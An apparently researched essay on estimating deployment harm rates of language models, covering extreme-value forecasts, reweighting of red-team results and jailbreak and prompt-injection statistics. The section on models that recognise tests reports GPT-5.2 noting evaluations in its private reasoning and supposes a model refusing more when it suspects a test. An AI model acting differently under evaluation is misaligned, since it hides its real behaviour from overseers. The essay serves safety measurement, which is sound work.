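Anthropic's 2025 forecasting method accepts that the worst prompts may be missing from a test and extrapolates to them from the worst ones that are present. It converts each test prompt's harm probability *h* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *h*), and takes the ten highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives reason to expect that these scores will often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity:

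ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*, so ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

Here ψ(*n*) is the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, and *a* and *b* come from fitting the line.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the line gives a harm probability of 10⁻⁶ for the one-in-100 prompt and 10⁻⁴ for the one-in-1,000 prompt. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and the straight line implies that it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in prompts. It becomes 2.7 for 10,000 prompts, 1.8 for 100,000 and 1.2 for a million. The worst of a million prompts should draw a harmful reply about 1 time in 15, although no test prompt did so more than about 1 time in 10,000.

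Anthropic tried this on machine-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. It used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of harm for any single request among 10,000 to 90,000 later ones. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. With 900 test requests and 90,000 later ones, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

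The method can also forecast the chance that a whole deployment contains at least one harmful reply. With 1,000 test requests, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. A developer can use them as a warning that trouble is likely, but they are too rough to determine whether a model meets a limit.

Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model to compute. Replies that gave the same instructions in different words did not count. A smaller test sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale word. In that test, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

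Importance sampling could replace the fixed sentence with a proper estimate for each prompt. Angell and colleagues tried this with 7,725 reworded harmful requests. They used the estimates for 30% of the requests to predict how bad the worst of the rest would be, and the predictions were close. But the random split probably put rewordings of the same request in both groups, so the held-out requests were not very new.

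### Forecasts that miss a kind of prompt

Anthropic's method assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. Even when they do, a small test can miss a rare kind of prompt. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of these. If it contains none, the forecast for a million prompts would still be about 1 in 15, but about 100 of those million prompts would use the trick. They would add 5 harms per 100,000 replies, which is four times the running example's entire rate.

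*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses the forecast error mathematically. Part of the error is noise, which tends to make the forecast too high with Anthropic's settings. This fits Anthropic's finding that only a third of its forecasts were too low. Another part depends on whether the worst scores follow a straight line or a curve, and can make the forecast too high or too low. Leaving a kind of prompt out of the test lowers the forecast.

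They then tested the method on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic. The score was the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast made from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. An offensive first word is a crude measure of harm, but the result suggests that the method can fail on real prompts even over a modest increase in scale.

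No formula can fix the forecast if common prompts carry no information about the rare kind. Schwarzer and Niekum instead train the model so that its worst scores fall closer to the line. With training designed to change the model as little as possible, this cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2, and the forecast improved on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. But they tested only kinds of prompt that the training had included, so the method may not work for kinds that nobody has thought of.

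Attackers also change their prompts once they see how a new model responds. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of prompts can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ enormously in their worst cases, given enough prompts. So even if a developer shows that next month's traffic will closely resemble last month's, its worst case could still be much worse.

### Putting the probabilities back into the harm rate

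In the formula *H* = Σ *p*(*x*) · *h*(*x*), sampling over replies improves only the estimate of *h*. A random sample of prompts from a log can supply *p*. Suppose the developer in the running example draws 10,000 prompts at random and learns each one's exact harm probability. Averaging those probabilities gives the harm rate with a relative error of 26%, compared with 289% from judging one ordinary reply to each prompt.

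The gain depends on harm being spread thinly over many prompts. In the running example, every attack works 1 time in 100. If instead one attack in 100 always works and the others never do, the harm rate is the same, but exact probabilities reduce the error only to 264%. The remaining error comes from which prompts are in the sample, and only sampling more prompts can reduce it.

Estimating each prompt's probability precisely also takes many judged replies. At 500 replies per prompt, 10,000 prompts would require five million. Judging one ordinary reply to each of five million prompts would give an error of 13%, half as large. For an average over traffic, it is better to draw a single weighted reply to each prompt. With an ideal copy that does harm half the time, 10,000 such replies would give an error of 37%, and a real copy would do worse. Angell and colleagues leave estimates for realistic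 traffic to future work.

None of this helps if the prompts come from the wrong traffic. In the running example, doubling the share of attacks nearly doubles the harm rate, even though each prompt's probability of harm stays the same. Sampling more replies from the model can't reveal what that share is.

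## Can red-team results be reweighted into a deployment rate?

Red-teamers find many more harmful replies than a random sample of traffic would contain, because they try dangerous prompts far more often than ordinary users do. Reweighting would correct for this by giving each kind of prompt a weight equal to its share of real traffic divided by its share of the red team's prompts.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose a simple version for fixed sets of test prompts. It multiplies the share of test prompts that a model fails to refuse by the share of real traffic in the same category. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of one benchmark's self-harm prompts and 95.1% of its hate prompts. Self-harm makes up 0.05% of WildChat's traffic and hate 0.14%, so the estimates are 1.1 and 6.9 per 100,000. They differ by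 a factor of six, although the failure rates differ by only a factor of two. (The published estimates for violence and sexual content do not follow from the published shares, apparently because of a mix-up between the two categories.)

In the running example, this could save a lot of labelling. Suppose a red team sends 10,000 attacks that are typical of real ones, and about 100 succeed. The success rate is then 1%, with a relative error of 10%. Someone then reads 100,000 prompts drawn at random from the log and finds about 100 attacks, so attacks are 0.1% of traffic, also with a relative error of 10%. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that attacks cause 1 harm per 100,000 replies overall, with a relative error of about 14%. A random sample of traffic would need five million labelled replies to reach the same precision.

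False positives also distort this estimate less. A false-positive rate of 0.1% far exceeds the true rate when the estimate comes from random traffic, but it adds only 0.1 per 100,000 here because attacks are a thousandth of the traffic.

The estimate depends on five assumptions. Someone must know how likely the red team was to try each prompt, and the red team must have tried every kind of prompt that matters. Its prompts must succeed as often as users' prompts of the same kind. The model must behave the same way in tests as in use, and the traffic must stay the same.

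### Self-driving cars, where the method works

Engineers who test self-driving cars come much closer to meeting these assumptions. Crashes are so rare that measuring their rate on ordinary roads would require driving an enormous distance, so they simulate unusually dangerous traffic and reweight the results to estimate the rate in ordinary traffic. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016), 1,000 simulated miles exposed the car to challenges that would take 2 to 20 million miles of real driving to encounter.

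Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a current version in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. They build simulated traffic in which other drivers act with probabilities estimated from recordings of real driving. At each moment, a program multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre a nearby car might make by the chance that it would cause a crash, then adds up the results for each car. It makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely for the car with the highest total, while the others keep driving naturally. Each run then gets an importance weight. For example, if drivers cut in dangerously 1 time in 10,000 and the test makes them do so half the time, a resulting crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash.

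*Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) explains that importance sampling works poorly when a driving scenario has many variables, so the test alters only the critical ones. Changing only one car at a time helps keep the weights stable. Importance sampling has the same problem with long replies from language models.

The natural probabilities also need checking against real-world data. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few crashes, so Liu, Wang and colleagues add human errors, such as overlooking a neighbouring car, to their simulation. They adjust the frequency of these errors until the simulated mix of crash types matches crash statistics. Nobody has a comparable model of chatbot users, and there are no public statistics on successful attacks to check one against.

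### Prompts that red-teamers keep because they work

A red-teamer usually reads each reply before writing the next prompt, so nobody can say afterwards how likely any one prompt was. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts this way has run one trial. A second trial would need a different person or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

Red-teamers also tend to report their best result. If each attack has a 1% chance of working per try, at least one of 50 tries succeeds 39.5% of the time. If attacks make up 0.1% of traffic, multiplying that share by 39.5% gives about 40 harmful replies per 100,000, when the true figure is 1. The single-try rate is correct even if real attackers try repeatedly, because each try produces a separate reply in the traffic.

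Published comparisons often mix success rates for the best of many replies with rates for a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which one attack method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 replies to each request, and the 31% from judging a single reply. They also took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study and sent each one unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a setting that makes replies more random. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The other study had reported 31% for a single reply and 88% for the best of 17 purpose-built attack methods, though it used a slightly different judge.

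More tries also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unaltered requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases, and 50% of the time when a language model judged the answers.

An analyst might try to recover the single-try rate *p* from the success rate *S* after *k* tries:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *S*)^(1/*k*)

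The formula works only if every target is equally easy to attack. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the model reads. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every target were equally easy, ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time and a hundred would succeed 99% of the time, so some targets must be much harder than others. Applying the formula to the hundred-attempt figure gives a single-attempt rate of 1.0%, about a fifth of the measured 4.7%.

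The stopping rule also affects the estimate. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears. Suppose each session runs until its first success, and each try has a 1% chance of succeeding. Averaging the sessions' success rates gives 4.7%, because a session that succeeds on the first try counts as 100%. Dividing total successes by total tries gives the correct 1%, but only if the team recorded its failures and didn't get better with practice.

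### Traffic that nobody tested

Even a complete record of attempts covers only the kinds of prompt the red team thought of. Kaur points out that a test with no harmful replies sets no upper limit on the harm rate in deployment without a justified assumption linking test results to real traffic. All the harm could come from prompts that are common in use but absent from the test.

An analyst can bound the error from untested kinds of prompts by estimating their share of traffic. If this share is *u*, those prompts add between 0 and *u* to the harm rate. At *u* = 0.01%, the upper limit rises by 10 per 100,000 replies, more than eight times the running example's entire rate.

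One can estimate *u* by sorting a random sample of real prompts into tested and untested kinds. If none of 30,000 prompts is of an untested kind, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit on *u* of 0.01%. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the example's harm rate would take 2.5 million prompts, again with none of an untested kind. But a judge who labelled the replies to those 2.5 million prompts would find about 30 harms, enough to estimate the rate directly with an error of 18%, so the red team's results would hardly be needed.

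The limit is much tighter if the analyst assumes that untested prompts succeed no more often than known attacks. At a success rate of 1 in 100, untested prompts would add at most 0.1 per 100,000. But this assumption is hard to defend, because developers cannot train a model specifically against attacks they don't know about.

The gaps in current tests are probably large. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test only for known risks with prompts fixed in advance, and two look for unforeseen risks. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries, so they do not represent ordinary use, though they were never meant to. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of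 no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

Testing only attacks can also hide an increase in harm. For the successor model in the running example, a reweighted attack test would show the harm rate falling from 1.0 to 0.5 per 100,000, while the true rate rises from 1.2 to 1.6.

### Same topic, different odds

Even if the red team has covered every topic, weighting by topic fails if red-teamers and users word their requests differently. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get around the target model's refusals. They estimated the probability that each version would elicit a harmful response.

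| Request | Model | Original wording | Most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| The same | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 in 10 million | 1.4 in 1,000 |
| How best to spread xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 in 10 million | 19% |
| The same | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% |

These are the worst of 25 rewordings, so a typical rewording would change the probability less. The smallest figures are also too small to check by direct sampling. But a red-teamer who rewords a request until it works selects the worst version in the same way.

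The resulting error can go in either direction. Suppose a topic makes up 0.1% of traffic. For 99% of users' wordings, the model produces a harmful reply one time in a million, and for the other 1%, the dangerous wordings, it does so one time in 10. The topic then contributes about 0.1 harmful replies per 100,000 replies overall. A red team that keeps only the dangerous wordings would estimate 10 per 100,000, which is a hundred times too high. A benchmark of 30 wordings picked at random has a 74% chance of including no dangerous ones, and its estimate would then be a thousand times too low.

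Finer categories help, but the analyst has to know which features of a prompt matter. In the table, the original and reworded requests have the same topic and apparent intent, and nearly the same length. Any category broad enough for an analyst to measure its share of traffic will probably contain prompts with very different harm probabilities.

Some test prompts don't belong in their category. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused include one for tips on using adult dating apps, a mostly harmless request. They judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Yu and colleagues' formula counts every reply that isn't a refusal as a harm, so answers to harmless requests would inflate the estimate.

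The judge may also make different mistakes on different replies. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that each produce harm in half of their replies. The judge is right 80% of the time for both, but it misses more harm from one and raises more false alarms about the other, so it flags 46% of the first model's replies and 60% of the second's. Attacks can cause a similar difference because some add strings of nonsense to a request, which may lead the model to produce confused replies that judges wrongly label as compliance. Error rates measured on red-team replies therefore may not hold for ordinary ones.

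### Models that recognise tests

Reweighting only changes how much each reply counts, so it can't correct for replies that would have been different outside a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

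Recognising a test when asked is different from noticing it unprompted. In 1.2% to 26.8% of runs of alignment tests for scheming and cheating on tasks, GPT-5.2 wrote in its private reasoning that it was being evaluated. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations. The other tests were mostly coding and mathematics problems, which the model often recognised by their format, such as exam-style questions. A red-teamer's attack may look more like a real user's message, so the model might notice red-teaming less often.

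If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, a reweighted estimate could be much too low. Suppose the model recognises 99% of red-team attacks and refuses 90% of the recognised attacks that would otherwise have worked. The measured success rate falls from 1% to 0.11%, and the estimate for attacks falls from 1 to 0.11 per 100,000. To correct the estimate, an analyst would need to know how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the red-team results don't show this.

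Developers also change the model in response to the results, so the results no longer describe the current model. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes the usual cycle, in which a red team looks for inputs that cause a catastrophe and the developer trains the model until those inputs no longer do. Testing the retrained model on the same prompts can make it look safer than it is. Suppose 1,000 equally common wordings of an attack work, the red team finds 100 of them, and training fixes only those. The retest will find no harm, but the harm rate from these wordings will have fallen by only 10%. In practice, training usually protects against some similar wordings too, but the retest doesn't measure how many.

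### Attackers who respond

Even a perfect estimate of how often attacks work isn't enough to give the harm rate, which also depends on how often people attack. In the running example, doubling attacks' share of traffic raises the harm rate from 1.2 to 2.2 per 100,000. The number of attacks may also depend on the model. *RAW* (2026) compared WildChat conversations in which the chatbot refused a request with similar conversations in which it didn't. After a refusal, 19.5% of the follow-up messages it classified escalated the request or tried a jailbreak, compared with 6.5% in the other group. A new model that refuses more often could therefore receive more attacks per user, at least at first, while a more permissive model might receive fewer because people get what they want without a jailbreak.

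Attackers also learn from one another. If someone posts a working prompt online, thousands of people can copy it, and its share of traffic rises from almost nothing to a measurable level within days. The Alignment Research Center adds that users may search harder than the red team did. So a red team's success rate after a week of work is a poor guide to what a large group of determined people will achieve in a year.

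Measuring the current share of attacks is easier than measuring the share of harmful replies, since attacks are about 80 times as common in the running example. But the labelling must be very accurate, because wrongly labelling 1 in 1,000 ordinary prompts as attacks would double the apparent share. The count may also miss some attacks, since well-disguised ones look like ordinary prompts and people planning attacks may have opted out of the log.

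### Testers inside the log

Some red-teaming takes place on the live product, so deployment logs can contain it. Williams and colleagues left out employees' conversations and still found that many of the real conversations GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from users informally trying out what the model could do.

A few testers can account for most of the harmful replies in a log. Suppose the chatbot in the running example gives ten million replies in a month, 120 of them harmful. If outside researchers also send it 10,000 attacks that month and 5% work, they add 500 harmful replies, and the measured rate rises from 1.2 to 6.2 per 100,000.

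To estimate harm to the public, the company should give its own red team's sessions a weight of zero, which is easy if the team uses registered accounts. Outside testers are harder to identify, because a researcher who asks for nerve agent instructions to see what happens sends the same words as someone who wants to make a nerve agent. Removing every session that looks like testing would also remove real attacks.

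The company can instead report the rate with and without the suspected testers. It can also count the accounts that received harmful replies. If 500 of 620 harmful replies went to three accounts, the rate is a poor estimate of how often other users receive them. The usual error formula would also greatly understate the uncertainty, because it is based on the assumption that harms are independent.

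### A direct comparison with real traffic

OpenAI has results that show how well an adversarial test tracks real traffic. It tests each new model on "Challenging Prompts", real users' prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Reweighting should be more likely to work with these prompts than with ones invented by a red team, because users wrote them and only the selection is adversarial.

Williams and colleagues compared these tests with deployment simulation for nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases. Measured rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of change in seven of those cases, and the simulation did so in 12.

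The gap is smaller than it looks. Three of the test's six misses were for extremism, on which every model scored 0%, so the test predicted no change each time. Without extremism, the test was right in seven of ten cases and the simulation in nine. Across all 27 cases, including the smaller changes, the test was right in 16 and the simulation in 20. On the 14 smaller changes alone, the test did slightly better, with nine right to the simulation's eight.

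Extremism shows why reweighting can fail. Every model had a perfect score on the test, but the harm rate in real traffic went from 0.1 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6 per 100,000. The first few figures must rest on very few cases, but any reweighting of a zero failure rate still gives an estimate of zero.

If each of the other categories had a fixed weight, its rate in real traffic divided by its failure rate on the test would be the same for every model. The table shows this ratio, in harms per 100,000 real replies for each percentage point of failure on the test.

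| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Harassment | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Sexual content | 12.9 | 8.0 | 22.7 | 16.4 |
| Self-harm | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 19.6 | 4.8 | 11.9 | 5.5 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.7 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| Hate | 1.0 | 2.4 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 | No failures on test |
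| Extremism | No failures on test | No failures on test | No failures on test | No failures on test |

The ratio is fairly steady for graphic violence, but it varies by a factor of nearly nine for hate. Applying GPT-5.1's hate ratio to GPT-5.2's test result would have given a forecast of 5 per 100,000, but the measured rate was 17.8. Some of the variation is probably noise, since a failure rate of 0.9% on the test may represent only one or two failed prompts.

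Williams and colleagues used a more flexible conversion, fitting a separate line for each category to the results of the three earlier models. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this conversion in six of nine categories. A preregistered comparison of average scores also favoured the simulation (p = 0.047). However, the team had corrected an error in the test-based forecasts after seeing the outcomes, and says the result should not be called confirmatory. With the original pre-release forecasts, the p-value was 0.13.

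A line fitted to three points is a weak basis for any forecast, so a developer with results from dozens of models might do better. The comparison also covers only one company's models and one kind of adversarial test. Still, it is the most direct evidence available, and it suggests that an adversarial test can help detect large changes in some categories without giving a usable rate.

### Drawing attacks at random

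The easiest of these problems to fix is the unknown chance of trying each prompt. A red team can write down a pool of attacks in advance, draw from it at random, and record each attack's probability of selection. Pairing each of 200 goals with each of 50 techniques, for example, gives a pool of 10,000 attacks. The team can give likely successes a higher chance of selection and use the recorded probabilities to correct for this exactly, as Pinterest does with its posts.

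Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers first specify what counts as success, how often attackers pursue each goal, and what resources and information attackers have. Two success rates can be compared only if they are valid measurements of comparable quantities. When people search freely, the team can treat each whole search as one sample, as the Alignment Research Center suggests, and ask how likely the red team is to find a failure. Repeating the search from scratch with different people would estimate that probability, but not how often a user's prompt causes a failure.

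The team should not treat similar attacks as independent. Kaur shows that if each attack technique supplies 25 prompts whose results have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 prompts provide only as much information as about 290 independent ones.

Sampling attacks at random from a red-team pool gives an unbiased estimate of the pool's success rate, but it doesn't make the pool resemble real attacks, because the people who wrote the pool chose which goals and techniques to include.

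### Connecting the test to real prompts

A developer can check whether the red-team pool resembles real attacks by picking out the attacks in a random sample of logged prompts and running both those and the pool's attacks on the same model. For example, if a sample of 100,000 prompts contains 100 attacks, the developer could generate 100 fresh replies to each. If the logged attacks succeed 1% of the time and the pool's attacks succeed 5% of the time, the pool's attacks are too effective to represent real ones.

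By this point, though, the real attacks are enough to estimate the rate without the pool. About 100 of their 10,000 replies would be harmful, and the relative error would be about 14%, including the uncertainty about attacks' share of traffic. This error estimate holds if every attack works equally often, as in the running example. If one attack in 100 always works and the others never do, a sample of 100 attacks has a 37% chance of containing none that work.

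Red-teaming can help the developer decide which real prompts to examine. The developer trains a classifier on the red team's successes, scores the logged prompts with it, and samples high-scoring prompts more often, recording each prompt's probability of selection. The prompts come from users, so they have realistic wording and give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. Every logged prompt has some chance of selection, so the sample can still include a kind of attack that the red team missed, as long as the log contains it.

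The gain may be modest, because most of the error again comes from harms the classifier misses. Suppose the classifier flags 1% of the ten million logged prompts in the running example, including 90% of the attacks. If the developer regenerates replies to all 100,000 flagged prompts and to 100,000 random prompts from the rest, the relative error is 46%, compared with 65% for 200,000 prompts drawn at random from the whole log.

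### Reporting frequency and success separately

A developer who cannot estimate a deployment rate can still publish attacks' share of traffic and their single-try success rate. Publishing the two separately is more useful than publishing their product, because readers can apply the success rate to their own traffic. Attacks like those in the running example would produce 10 harms per 100,000 replies on a security forum where they make up 1% of prompts, but 0.1 on a homework site where they make up 0.01%. The developer could also publish the share of traffic that belongs to untested kinds, which would show how much harm the calculation could have missed.

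The success rate should come with the number of tries and a measure of how much it depends on the details of the attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes two such measures. One is the gap between an attack's best success rate and its average across all the settings tested. The other is the share of requests for which the attack succeeds in at least one setting. An analyst estimating a harm rate needs results for each setting, weighted by how often attackers use it, but the gap at least shows how misleading the best rate could be.

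Current reports rarely contain enough detail for reweighting. VentureBeat compared four developers' results on prompt injection and found that they used different tests, and that only Anthropic showed how success rises with the number of attempts. Even exact counts can leave the rate per reply unclear. Anthropic's report on its older Claude 2 model gave four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but Kaur notes that the company sampled five replies to each prompt and didn't give the number of harmful replies. The rate per reply could be from 0.24%, if one reply to each of those four prompts was harmful, to 1.2%, if all five were. In a preliminary review of nine developers' reports, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harms and trials.
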